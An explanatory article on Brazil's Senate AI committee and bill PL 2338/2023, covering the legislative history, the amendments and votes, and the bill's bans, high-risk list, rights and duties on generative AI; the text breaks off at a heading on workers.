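# Brazil's Senate committee on artificial intelligence (CTIA) and AI bill PL 2338/2023

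## What was the Senate's AI committee, and where did its bill come from?

The Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (CTIA, from its Portuguese initials) was a committee of Brazil's Federal Senate. It worked from August 2023 to December 2024 to turn several competing bills on artificial intelligence into one general AI law. Its main text was PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill, no. 2338 of 2023). Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, had introduced it in May 2023, starting from a draft by a group of legal experts. The Senate passed the committee's version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which has not finished considering it.

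### How a bill moves through Congress

Congress has 81 senators and 513 deputies. A bill starts in one house and the other must review it. When several bills address the same subject, a house can order them to be handled together by one rapporteur, the legislator who reports on them, judges the amendments and writes the text put to the vote. The rapporteur can propose changes to a bill or offer a substitute, a full replacement text that formally counts as a single amendment. If the house adopts the substitute, the other bills in the group lapse.

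The approved text then goes to the other house under article 65 of the constitution. If that house rejects it, the bill fails. If it passes the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president to sign or veto. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the house where it started, which makes Congress's final decision on the changes. The Chamber had acted first on AI.

### The bill the Chamber had already passed

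Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 on 4 February 2020, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill 21/2020 approved by House of Representatives*. The rapporteur, Deputy Luisa Canziani, wrote a substitute, which the Chamber passed on 29 September 2021. The vote was 413 to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021). The Câmara dos Deputados' summary of that day's sitting (2021) includes a vote on a motion to take the bill off the agenda, which evidently failed.

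The bill mainly set out principles. Palhares (2021), in *Câmara dos Deputados aprova Projeto de Lei que cria Marco Legal*, lists non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, security and accountability among them. Another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), adds the encouragement of self-regulation through codes of conduct, and the freedom of business models. According to the Câmara dos Deputados (2023), the approved text allowed this freedom only where business models did not conflict with the law itself. The text also called for harmony with existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumers and competition. It directed future liability rules towards fault, so a victim would normally have to show that someone was at fault. However, companies would be liable for harm to consumers regardless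 of fault, in line with the Consumer Protection Code. Oversight stayed with whichever public body already covered the sector.

Canziani told the Chamber that the text drew on the best regulatory experience in the world, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*. Business groups wanted the text to stay general. The *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), published by ABES, the Brazilian software companies' association, backed Canziani's substitute and argued that a law based on principles would both guarantee fundamental rights and leave room for innovation.

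Critics thought the bill too thin. A commentary on the news site RedeGN complains that it had no provisions on excessive risk and no guidance on governance or on the private sector's part in writing codes of conduct. The commentary also repeats a charge from several sources that the text suited the big technology companies. The criticism about codes of conduct is hard to reconcile with Mayer Brown's summary, which says the bill promoted such codes. The criticism about risk is more convincing, because the bill set out values for developers and public bodies but did not classify uses of AI by their potential harm or ban any of them.

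### The Commission of Jurists

On 17 February 2022 Pacheco created a Commission of Jurists by an act of the Senate's presidency, as its chair recalled in a meeting that the Senado Federal (the Federal Senate) transcribed. Pacheco asked the commission to draft a substitute for three bills: the Chamber's PL 21/2020 and two senators' bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. The commission had eighteen members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur.

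The jurists started work on 30 March 2022. They held public hearings grouped by theme, including a day on concepts and the classification of AI, and collected written contributions from different sectors. They approved their final report, with a draft law attached, on 6 December 2022. Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, point out that the report drew on the recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as PL 21/2020 had done. The two camps therefore agreed on many principles but disagreed about whether principles were enough.

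One of the jurists, Bruno Bioni, co-directs Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation. The organisation says in *The Artificial Intelligence legislation in Brazil* (2024) that it took part in the drafting, so its later judgements of the bill come from an interested party.

### What Pacheco introduced in May 2023

Pacheco had commissioned the jurists to draft a substitute for the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and they delivered one. On 3 May 2023 he introduced their draft as a new Senate bill, PL 2338/2023, instead. The decision to file a separate bill was his, although the RedeGN commentary attributes it to the jurists. The commentary finds no reason for the new bill in their report and mentions rivalry between the houses as one possible explanation. If the Senate had amended PL 21/2020, the Chamber would have had the final say on the changes. Because PL 2338/2023 started in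 the Senate, the Senate has the final say on any changes the Chamber makes.

The committee's later work plan, Senado Federal's *Proposta Plano de Trabalho* (2023), sums up the new bill as a set of rights for affected people, a classification of risks, rules on governance and civil liability, a duty to report serious incidents, and an authority to enforce it all. In more detail:

- **Rights.** People affected by an AI system could demand to know that they were dealing with one, ask for an explanation of its decisions, contest decisions with significant effects on them, and call for human involvement. The bill also gave them rights against discrimination and to the protection of their data.
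- **Risk.** Suppliers had to make a preliminary assessment of each system before putting it on the market. The bill prohibited uses of excessive risk, such as general scoring of citizens by the state. It allowed high-risk uses, in hiring or credit for example, under extra duties.
- **Liability.** A supplier or operator had to repair the harm a system caused. For high-risk systems the victim did not need to prove fault. For the rest the law would presume fault, and the company would have to disprove it.
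- **Regulator.** The federal executive would designate an authority to apply the law, but the bill did not name one.

Pacheco's bill was stricter on liability than the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, wherever the victim was not a consumer. Under the Chamber's bill, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a private company's automated system would usually have had to prove negligence by a company whose internal workings they could not see. Pacheco's bill classed hiring as a high-risk use, so the applicant would not have had to prove fault. It also created duties that applied before any harm occurred, which the Chamber's principles did not, and provided for an authority to enforce them across sectors.

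### The committee and its members

Pacheco also wrote the request that set up the CTIA, Request 722/2023. The committee's official file, Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023), shows that the Senate received the request, approved it and named the members on 15 August 2023. The committee had 120 days to examine the bills that followed from the jurists' report and any new ones on the subject. The next day, the Senate's presidency ordered that the related bills be considered together. Besides PL 2338/2023 and PL 21/2020, the final group contained PL 5051/2019 (principles for AI), PL 5691/2019 (a national AI policy), PL 872/2021 (the use of AI), PL 3592/2023 (AI-made images and voices of dead people), PL 210/2024 (also principles for AI) and PL 266/2024 (AI that assists doctors, lawyers and judges).

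The committee had thirteen full members and thirteen alternates. Pacheco's Social Democratic Party held three of the full seats. Podemos and the Liberal Party, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro, held two each, and six other parties held one each, including the Workers' Party of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Parties of the centre and right held ten of the thirteen full seats. One member, Styvenson Valentim, had written both 2019 bills in the bundle, and another, Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, had written PL 872/2021.

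By prior agreement, the members elected Carlos Viana of Podemos as chair and Marcos Pontes of the Liberal Party as vice-chair, both by acclamation. Pontes is a former astronaut who had been Bolsonaro's science minister. The election probably took place on 16 August, the date of the meeting according to its official result, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 1ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023). A footnote in the agenda of the next meeting, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023), gives 17 August.

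Eduardo Gomes, also of the Liberal Party, became rapporteur. This put an opposition senator in charge of reporting on a bill that came from the Senate's president and contained a strong list of rights. Gomes already had experience with the subject. In a speech transcribed by the Senado Federal, he recalled chairing the joint committee on the 2018 measure that created the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. He was also first signatory of the proposal that became Constitutional Amendment 115 of 2022, which made data protection a fundamental right. He had opened the first meeting of the Commission of Jurists before handing over to Cueva, and in August 2023 he was chairing the Senate's permanent committee on communication and digital law.

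### Early disagreements

The second meeting, on 12 September 2023, lasted 33 minutes and was meant only to approve a work plan. But the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), already contains most of the points that were later disputed.

In his plan, Gomes called Pacheco's bill the most mature proposal so far. Viana was less enthusiastic. He praised the jurists' work but said that a legal contribution could not override growth and the development of new fields. He worried that developers and deployers (the companies that put AI systems to use) would leave Brazil if the law intimidated them. He thought developers already cared about protecting data and avoiding discrimination, and he wanted a law that encouraged the sector and did not "castrate" it. His view differed from the premise of the jurists' draft that companies needed binding duties.

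Pontes objected to an item in the plan headed "innovation and the precautionary principle". He compared AI with nuclear technology, which has good and bad uses, and accepted limits that protected individuals' privacy and other interests. But he thought those limits were enough. He argued that extra caution at the innovation stage might only stop in Brazil what another country allowed, and Brazilians would then import the result. This argument applies better to research and early development than to systems already making decisions about people, which were the main target of Pacheco's bill. Gomes accepted Pontes's suggestions.

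Gomes, the rapporteur, then added a topic of his own, the choice of regulator, and predicted that it would cause the first real clash. Pacheco's bill had left that choice to the executive. Gomes was already leaning towards the ANPD before the committee had heard any witnesses. He said that AI touched the work of every existing agency, but that the ANPD was perhaps the closest fit and needed strengthening.

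### The hearings of autumn 2023

The work plan allowed about 90 days for hearings and written contributions and 15 for writing the report. The committee held ten hearings in just over two weeks, with close to seventy speakers.

| Date | Subject | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | The jurists' report | Laura Schertel Mendes, Bruno Bioni and three other jurists |
| 18 October | Universities and research | The director of the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing |
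| 19 October | Definitions, fundamental rights, types of AI | Lucas Borges de Carvalho (ANPD), Nina da Hora (Instituto da Hora) |
| 19 October | Health | Medical and computing professors |
| 24 October | Models of regulation | Miriam Wimmer (ANPD), Abraão Balbino e Silva (Anatel, the telecoms regulator), Loren Spíndola (ABES) |
| 25 October | Competitiveness, education, work | Affonso Nina (Brasscom, a technology industry association), the judge Caroline Tauk, Time'i Awaete (Instituto Janeraka) |
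| 26 October | Rights, risk, liability, human oversight | Estela Aranha (Ministry of Justice), Cynthia Picolo (Lapin, a policy institute), Carlos Affonso de Souza (Abranet, an internet industry association) |
| 31 October | Elections and information | Renata Mielli (Internet Steering Committee), Marcelo Rech (National Association of Newspapers) |
| 31 October | Crime and criminal justice | Rony Vainzof (Fiesp, São Paulo's industry federation), Tarcízio da Silva (Mozilla Foundation), an official of the European Commission |
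| 1 November | Industry, farming, finance, public sector, courts | Daniel Stivelberg (Zetta), Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello (National Council of Justice) |

Two of these hearings addressed questions central to the choice between the Chamber's bill and Pacheco's. The hearing on 26 October covered both principles-based and risk-based regulation. The one on 24 October compared central with decentralised enforcement, and a single regime with separate rules for each sector. Two agencies with an obvious stake in the answer attended.

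No trade union spoke at the hearing on work, and none of the ten hearings was about copyright, although it had its own heading in the work plan. Unions and musicians did not get to speak until July 2024, when a draft already existed.

### A rival text from the vice-chair

On 28 November 2023, almost four weeks after the last hearing, Pontes filed a substitute. The bill's official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists it as Amendment 1. Because a substitute replaces the whole text, adopting it would have displaced the jurists' draft before Gomes had produced any version of his own. Pontes's remarks in September suggest he wanted firm limits where individuals could be harmed and as little burden as possible on innovation before that point. Gomes eventually accepted the amendment only in part and kept PL 2338/2023 as the bill to approve.

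By then the committee's first 120 days were nearly over. On 12 December the Senate granted it another 120 at Viana's request, and Gomes did not present a preliminary report until April 2024.

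## How did the committee rewrite the bill in 2024, and how did the Senate pass it?

Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, produced seven versions of the bill between April and December 2024. By the third version, he had reworked almost every part of Pacheco's text. Most of the later changes reduced what companies would have to do, although a few added duties. The dates and amendment counts in this table come from Senado Federal's timeline of the bill.

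| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Preliminary text | Opened the new draft to comment |
| 7 June | First report | Full substitute, with labels on AI-generated content |
| 18 June | New report | Accepted 15 more amendments in full and 10 in part |
| 4 July | Supplementary report | Accepted 5 more in full and 7 in part |
| 28 November | Supplementary report | Made the preliminary assessment voluntary and widened the exemptions |
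| 3 December | Supplementary report | Accepted amendments taking internet applications off the high-risk list |
| 5 December | Supplementary report | Added a clause on free expression |

### What Gomes had changed by June

Gomes read his report on 18 June. According to the Senate's transcript, he kept PL 2338/2023 as the base because it was the broadest of the bills. Most of the others set out principles it already contained, and the rest dealt with single uses of AI. He also kept the bill's main structure of rights, risk classes and duties to report serious incidents.

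Gomes replaced the jurists' liability rules, which had spared the victims of high-risk systems from proving fault, with the general rules of the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code. He argued that much AI was already part of daily life and that these laws had proved adequate. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a company's AI system, for example, would lose the exemption from proving fault. Gomes softened the change by accepting amendments from Alessandro Vieira and Rogério Carvalho on shifting the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position to prove the case.

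Gomes also revised nearly every entry on the high-risk list so that it would not cover whole sectors of the economy. He rejected proposals by Izalci Lucas of the Liberal Party to limit the entire law to high-risk systems and to delete the list of them. Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, wanted to take credit scoring off the list and to stop regulators from changing the list later. Gomes rejected the first proposal because credit decisions have serious consequences for people, and the second because Congress legislates too slowly to keep up with new uses.

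In June, Gomes made the bill stricter in some ways, adding a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons and a section on general-purpose and generative AI. He also settled on the ANPD to coordinate a new network of regulators, the SIA, while the agencies for each sector would keep their powers. He took most of the definitions and principles, and the idea of a chapter on promoting innovation, from the rival substitute by Marcos Pontes, the vice-chair.

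### Why the vote slipped from June to December

The committee was due to consider the report on 12 June. Senators filed 21 amendments the day before, and the meeting was cancelled, though no reason is listed in the timeline. At the next meeting, on 18 June, Viana complained that the committee had been trying to present the report for three weeks and that new discussions kept coming up. He warned senators not to use requests and amendments to delay the vote, which he wanted before the July recess.

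Pontes, who had chaired most of the 2023 hearings, objected to the hurry. He pointed out that the speakers had discussed Pacheco's text and that Gomes's was substantially different, so he wanted another round of hearings. Fabiano Contarato of the Workers' Party replied that the committee had already held ten hearings with more than 80 guests, and that senators could continue the debate in the plenary and the Chamber. Pontes's argument was stronger, since nobody in 2023 could have commented on rules that Gomes had not yet written. After 48 hours of negotiation, Gomes himself called his report partial and said it contained things he disagreed with.

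After Gomes read the report, Contarato and another senator, Weverton, asked for time to study it, and Viana granted this to all members. The request fitted Contarato's wish to move on, because the rules allow such a pause only once and nobody could ask for another when the bill came back. The committee then approved Pontes's request for five more hearings.

After three of the hearings, Gomes read a supplementary report on 4 July. He accepted twelve more amendments, in full or in part, from Marcos Rogério, Laércio Oliveira, Izalci Lucas, Carlos Portinho and Vanderlan Cardoso. Viana put the bill on the agenda for 9 July. That day Marcos Rogério, a Liberal Party senator, filed separate requests to postpone the discussion and the vote, and the committee put the matter off. It next took up the bill's text on 28 November, when Viana declared the two requests moot.

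The committee's term was due to end in August. The Senate had extended it twice by June, and Gomes counted five extensions by late November. He described them as a response to requests from every sector for more time.

An absence may also explain the long gap. When Viana reopened the discussion on 28 November, he greeted Gomes "after four, almost five months of leave and absence", according to Senado Federal's transcript. The phrase could refer to either man, but the leave was probably Viana's, because Gomes replied by welcoming him back.

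### The hearings on the new text

The committee held four of the five extra hearings, with 32 speakers. The first, on 1 July, dealt with how to classify risk, on which most of the bill's duties depend. None of its seven speakers represented a rights group or trade union. Five came from companies or business associations, including ABES (software), CNI (the national confederation of industry), Abria (AI companies) and Conselho Digital (a digital industry body). A sixth was a consultant to Movimento Brasil Competitivo, which promotes competitiveness, and a member of the national data protection council.

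Rights groups spoke the next day. Paula Guedes represented Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights organisations, alongside speakers from Reporters Without Borders and Transparência Brasil. The trade union federation CUT and associations of technology and telecoms companies also took part.

The hearing on 3 July covered governance and algorithmic impact assessments. Google Brasil's government relations manager and an executive of Febraban, the banks' federation, shared the panel with the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, an association of children's authors and a representative of voice actors. The last hearing, on 4 September, covered self-regulation and good practice. Its five speakers included CNI again and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association based in Washington.

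### The November text

On 28 November Gomes presented a version that loosened several requirements. He made the preliminary assessment a recommended practice instead of a duty, with incentives for those who carried it out. He linked the change to an amendment by Mara Gabrilli, which he accepted in part, and later justified the change as respect for economic freedom.

Gomes also exempted private, non-commercial use by individuals, and research, development and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real conditions. He removed the requirement that companies appoint a person in charge of AI governance. At Izalci Lucas's request, he also dropped large scale as a criterion for high risk, because most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data and the criterion could have classified too many of them as high risk.

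Viana reopened the period for amendments until 2 December and set the vote for the 3rd. Senators filed 47 amendments on the last day.

### The dispute over social media

The text still listed as high-risk certain AI systems of "internet applications", a term that in Brazilian law covers social networks and other online services. These systems would have remained legal but faced extra duties. Gomes had explained the concern in his June report, warning that recommendation systems on large platforms could skew political debate and sort people into closed groups that hear only their own ideas. Yet Viana had insisted the same day that the bill had nothing to do with fake news or limits on opinion.

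Senators had been contesting this item since June. Three of the December amendments removed it: no. 153 by Marcos Rogério, no. 165 by Mecias de Jesus and no. 183 by Izalci Lucas. Gomes's report of 3 December already counted them as accepted, at least in part. The committee postponed that day's meeting to the 5th. Viana later told the plenary that he had suspended a session so that Gomes could remove rules on social networks, because he agreed with those who objected to them. He gave no date, but his account would be consistent with the postponed meeting of 3 December.

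Senado Federal's transcript of the 5 December meeting sets out what Gomes changed:

- He removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list.
- Regulators could no longer add new uses to that list because of risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. This also came from Marcos Rogério's amendment 153.
- He deleted an article that linked generative AI to information integrity, free expression and access to information.
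- He added a new article, from Marcos Rogério's amendment 157, to prevent readings of the law that would restrict free expression.

The bill still listed information integrity among its foundations and definitions, and kept it in the rules on reporting serious incidents. Gomes rejected Marcos Rogério's amendment 154, which dealt with the same subject.

Gomes defended the removal, saying that the item was too generic and that imprecise wording could harm free expression. Marcos Rogério objected to the concept of information integrity itself, which the text defined in terms of reliability, accuracy and consistency. He asked who would decide what was reliable, and warned of a "ministry of truth". He also connected the issue to the case the Supreme Court was then hearing on the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law, and argued that only elected representatives could legitimately regulate these matters.

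Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party called the disagreement artificial. He said the bill was about those who produce AI, not those who spread false news, and that someone who pays for an article from an AI system should get accurate information. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, defended information integrity as a protection against deepfakes. He praised the report as a whole but said he wanted to reopen amendments 153 and 157 in the plenary.

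The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Costa's example supports duties on generative AI, but it does not show why a social network's ranking of other people's posts should count as high-risk. Marcos Rogério's objection is strong against a regulator that judges whether information is true, but weaker against the high-risk list, which would have put extra duties on a platform's systems without determining which posts were legal. Oddly, his amendment, which the committee adopted in the name of free expression, also stopped regulators from citing a threat to free expression as a reason to add a use to the list.

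Vague wording doesn't fully explain the outcome either, because Gomes could have narrowed the item. Rogério Carvalho's amendment 189 offered a narrower version, covering large-scale distribution and amplification of content on services open to minors. Gomes rejected it, saying that the bill already protected children by banning AI for producing sexual abuse material, but that ban does not cover the ranking of content. Viana's account of the suspended session suggests that the item had to be removed for the bill to pass.

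### Who influenced the text?

Outside groups clearly supplied some of the amendments. Laércio Oliveira, who had filed nearly 30 by 18 June, said that people who knew the subject better brought ideas to senators, who turned them into amendments. He had received many visitors about AI in the previous ten days but did not name them. Viana said that participants in earlier hearings had put forward 40 amendments, and asked why the same sector now needed 40 or 50 more. Gomes demanded that companies and associations put their names to their proposals, and said that those who wanted no regulation at all should admit it.

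These remarks are evidence of lobbying, but they do not connect a particular company to a particular change. Technology companies stood to gain when Gomes made the preliminary assessment voluntary and took internet applications off the high-risk list, and Google had sent a speaker to a hearing. Neither fact shows that a company asked for these changes, and the senators who proposed removing internet applications had their own political reasons.

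In the plenary, Gomes, the rapporteur, thanked specialists who had helped prepare his report, including Laura Schertel Mendes and Bruno Bioni, both members of the original Commission of Jurists. Bioni also co-directs Data Privacy Brasil, a rights organisation. Gomes also listed dozens of contributors, including Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the consumer institute Idec, and industry bodies such as Brasscom and Conselho Digital.

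Artists ran the most visible campaign. On 5 December, Randolfe Rodrigues read out the names of musicians, actors and writers who had signed a letter supporting Gomes's report because it protected copyright, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres. Marcos Rogério thought the rules belonged in the copyright law instead, but he told the committee that he had not pressed his amendment after Gomes relayed the arguments of groups that had appealed to both senators. Senators rarely connect such appeals to their own decisions in public, though Rogério also cited respect for the rapporteur's position.

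Gomes said the final text had the support of Febraban, São Paulo's industry federation Fiesp, the private health confederation CNSaúde, the culture and broadcasting sectors and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. CNI had indicated that it broadly agreed. He did not say whether the coalition's support extended to the deletions concerning social media.

### The votes of 5 and 10 December

The committee approved the report on 5 December by symbolic vote, after Viana declared a consensus. Senators had filed 198 amendments and withdrawn four. Gomes accepted 28 in full and 56 in part, and rejected the other 110, counting a correction he made five days later. Some amendments only corrected the wording, so these numbers do not measure how much each one changed.

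In his last changes, he removed requirements for algorithmic impact assessments that he considered excessive, and required regulators to give fuller reasons for adding a use to the high-risk list. But he refused to close the list, arguing that companies with dangerous but unlisted uses would gain an unfair advantage. In June he had rejected an amendment by Vieira that extended the duties on general-purpose AI to generative systems, but he now accepted it.

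The plenary approved urgent treatment the same day but postponed the vote until 10 December. Senators filed 45 more amendments in the meantime. Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of his, and Gomes recommended rejecting all the rest, including Amin's rival 16-article substitute and his proposal to delete the whole chapter on rights. Gomes kept the committee's compromise on information integrity. He rejected Amin's amendment 201, which would have removed every mention of the subject, and Costa's amendment 218, which would have restored the deleted passages. He also rejected Costa's amendment 217, which would have put internet applications back on the high-risk list.

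Party leaders can ask for a separate vote on an amendment, and they had made three such requests. The Liberal Party's request concerned copyright, and that of the Progressives, Amin's party, concerned high-risk systems and the regulator's powers. The Workers' Party used its request for an amendment on AI that endangers minors or produces explicit content without consent, rather than to reopen the social media question, despite what its senators had said five days earlier. Under a deal that Gomes described to the plenary, the parties withdrew all three requests on the understanding that the Chamber could still improve the text. The deal protected the copyright rules from a separate vote, which Costa welcomed, but it also meant that senators never voted separately on the social media changes. Costa said he would still have liked social networks to count as high-risk, but called the bill the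 best available at that moment.

Eduardo Girão of the Novo party tried to delay the vote by requesting a special debate with eleven business organisations, including ABES, Brasscom and CNI, according to the Senate's transcript of the session. He complained that the committee had approved the report only the previous Thursday and that senators had not seen the final wording. Pacheco, who was presiding over the vote on his own bill, refused. He cited twelve hearings by the jurists, fourteen by the committee and a plenary debate on AI on 11 June. Gomes added that each organisation on Girão's list had been heard at least five times.

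Girão's complaint about the final wording had some basis. Amin argued that only the president of the republic could propose creating a body like the SIA, and during the session Gomes changed the text to authorise the executive to create it. Gomes also told Amin he would take up his suggestions on which systems should not count as high-risk. However, the official result lists only one wording change, in article 44, and Amin's amendment lapsed with the others.

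Girão also feared that the vague high-risk category would allow "disguised censorship", that bureaucracy would drive investment abroad, and that the limits on data mining would hold back AI development. Viana answered that not one line of the bill threatened free expression.

The Senate then passed the substitute by symbolic vote, so there is no count of those in favour. The official timeline names four senators who voted against: Girão, Cleitinho, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. A substitute needs a second round in the Senate, but this one became final without another vote because nobody proposed further amendments. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

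## What would the Senate's text require, and of whom?

The bill would place most of its duties on companies and public bodies that build or use AI for decisions with serious effects on people. Data Privacy Brasil published its analysis before the final vote, but it still applies to the bill the Senate passed because the Senate changed only the wording of one article in the committee's text.

### Who the law would cover

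Article 1 exempts private use, research before a system reaches the market, national defence, and services that only store or carry data. Consumer, environmental and data protection laws still apply to the research. Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted a further exemption for scientific and open-source systems that are not high-risk. Gomes replied in his *Complementação de Voto* that the research exemption was already broad, but his reply doesn't address open-source systems already in public use.

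Article 77 leaves another area, the circulation of online content, to future laws. Marcos Rogério's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* proposed that only specific legislation could regulate such circulation, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts, where free expression might suffer. The Câmara dos Deputados' slide presentation on the Senate text, *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, lists content moderation among the exemptions. The committee also removed social media algorithms from the high-risk list, so the bill would do little about how platforms rank posts.

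Everyone else falls into one or more of three roles. A developer builds a system, or commissions one, to sell or offer under its own name. A distributor makes the system available for others to use. A deployer uses it in its own name or for its own benefit. Article 32, on cooperation between them, limits each one's duties to the extent of its participation in the chain.

Under article 18, a deployer that substantially changes a system, or uses it for a new purpose, can move into a different role and take on new responsibilities. Three amendments would have removed the reference to a change of purpose. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself raise the risk. For example, a general chatbot poses more risk when an employer uses it to rank job applicants.

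### Prohibited uses

Article 13 bans systems of excessive risk. Data Privacy Brasil lists seven kinds:

- systems that induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights;
- systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to the same effect;
- predictions of crime or reoffending from someone's personality traits or past behaviour;
- systems that enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material;
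- illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens by the state for access to services;
- autonomous weapons;
- live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions.

Data Privacy Brasil thinks the first ban would cover chatbots that play characters and encourage harmful behaviour. It cites the case of a 14-year-old in the United States who died after using one compulsively. This reading may be too broad, because Gomes described the ban on abuse material as applying to systems with that purpose. If the same test applies to the first ban, it would not cover a chatbot that does harm without being designed to. Gomes also put off Senator Nelsinho Trad's proposal on "interactive AI" for later study.

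The ban on predicting crime is also hard to reconcile with the high-risk list, which allows administrative authorities to use profiles of individuals to predict violations, subject to extra duties. The regulators would have to work out where the permitted profiling ends.

### Live facial recognition by the police

The exceptions to the biometric ban would let the authorities scan faces in public in four situations:

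1. In a criminal investigation or trial, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other way to get the proof. Minor offences do not qualify.
2. To find victims of crime or missing people, or when there is a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
3. When someone is caught committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge.
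4. To recapture escaped defendants, carry out arrest warrants or enforce restrictions ordered by a court.

Data Privacy Brasil opposed this use of facial recognition throughout 2024. The Senate's text permits it with safeguards. Any use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, respect due process and data protection law, and guard against discrimination, and the responsible public authority must review what the algorithm infers. But the fourth exception, for arrest warrants, is hard to keep narrow because there are always outstanding warrants, and a camera looking for one wanted person has to scan everyone who walks past. The original bill, in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), also required a separate federal law before the police could use such systems, and had no exception for warrants.

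The EU's AI Act is stricter on this point. Its article 5 lets police search for suspects this way only if the crime is listed in the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases.

### The high-risk list

Article 14 lists uses that remain legal under extra duties. They include:

- safety systems for critical infrastructure, and self-driving vehicles in public areas;
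- student selection and assessment;
- recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of workers;
- access to essential public and private services, and the ranking of emergency calls;
- help for judges in establishing facts or applying the law;
- medical diagnosis and procedures;
- crime analysis, the assessment of evidence by administrative authorities, and immigration decisions;
- emotion recognition from biometric data.

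The list covers medical systems only where there is a significant risk to health, and student selection systems only where they are a determining factor. Credit scoring had its own entry in the 2023 bill but has none in Data Privacy Brasil's account of the final list. On that account, the list would cover a lender's system only if credit is an essential service.

Article 15 would let regulators add uses to the list based on how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. In December, Gomes added a requirement for fuller reasons to article 16, drawing on an amendment by Mecias de Jesus. This reasonably addresses the fear of arbitrary decisions, though companies still can't be sure a use will stay off the list.

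### Checking a system before use

Under Article 12, companies "may" carry out a preliminary assessment. This was a duty until Gomes made it voluntary in the name of economic freedom. Companies have an incentive to do one because they can use the result as evidence that they meet the law's requirements on safety, transparency and ethics. The assessment remains compulsory for generative AI, according to the Chamber's slides.

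A company that skipped the assessment would still have to meet the duties on high-risk systems. The SIA, the network of regulators, would publish a list of these systems, and the competent authority could correct a company's classification. But the 2023 bill also required providers to record why they had judged a system not to be high-risk. Without that record, regulators would find it harder to spot a mistaken classification before someone complained.

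The algorithmic impact assessment is compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 25 places it on the developer or deployer that puts the system on the market. They can choose their own method, but must at least cover:

- the risks and benefits for fundamental rights;
- the measures that reduce the risks;
- how well those measures work.

Each company could ask the others in the chain for information, within the limits of trade secrecy. Regulators would decide when companies must submit the assessment, and would have to consider the system's whole life cycle when writing the detailed rules. Public bodies that use biometric identification, for instance in airports, would also have to do an assessment. Several senators wanted to loosen these rules further in December, but Gomes refused, pointing out that he had already relaxed them considerably.

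Companies with high-risk systems must also document and test them, reduce bias and define the degree of human supervision. Under article 42 they must report serious incidents. A public database would list high-risk systems, with help from the sector regulators.

### What affected people could demand

Article 5 gives everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, three rights: to know that they are dealing with AI, to have their privacy and data protected, and not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination. Systems for vulnerable groups must use language suited to the age and understanding of their users. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) objects that the text doesn't define vulnerable groups, which could lead to disputes over who counts as vulnerable.

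Article 6 also gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to demand an explanation, contest a decision, and have a human review it. The explanation must be free and in simple language. These rights are narrower than those in the 2023 bill, which applied the right to an explanation to every AI system and set a fifteen-day deadline. The Senate text replaces that deadline with a reasonable time and lets regulators set the details.

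Trade secrets can limit the explanation, and the state of technology can limit all three rights. Mecias de Jesus wanted further conditions, including technical feasibility and usefulness, but Gomes answered that the text was already balanced. The added conditions would have weakened the rights most where a system was hardest to explain, which is also where a rejected applicant or patient most needs an explanation.

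### General-purpose and generative AI

The bill has a separate category, systemic risk, for general-purpose and generative systems that could seriously harm the fundamental rights of individuals or society, because its high-risk list is based on uses and these systems have many different uses. Article 30 requires their developers to describe the model, document its risks and publish a summary of the training data. They must also write technical documentation and instructions that other companies in the supply chain can understand.

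Four amendments would have confined these duties to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected them because the text already limited the duties to systems with systemic risk. His answer is convincing because a developer can't know in advance everything its customers will do with a general model, so waiting for a high-risk use would often mean acting too late. However, systemic risk is a vague test.

Systems that generate images, audio, video or text must also include an identifier that lets others check where the content came from, as far as technology allows.

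### Workers

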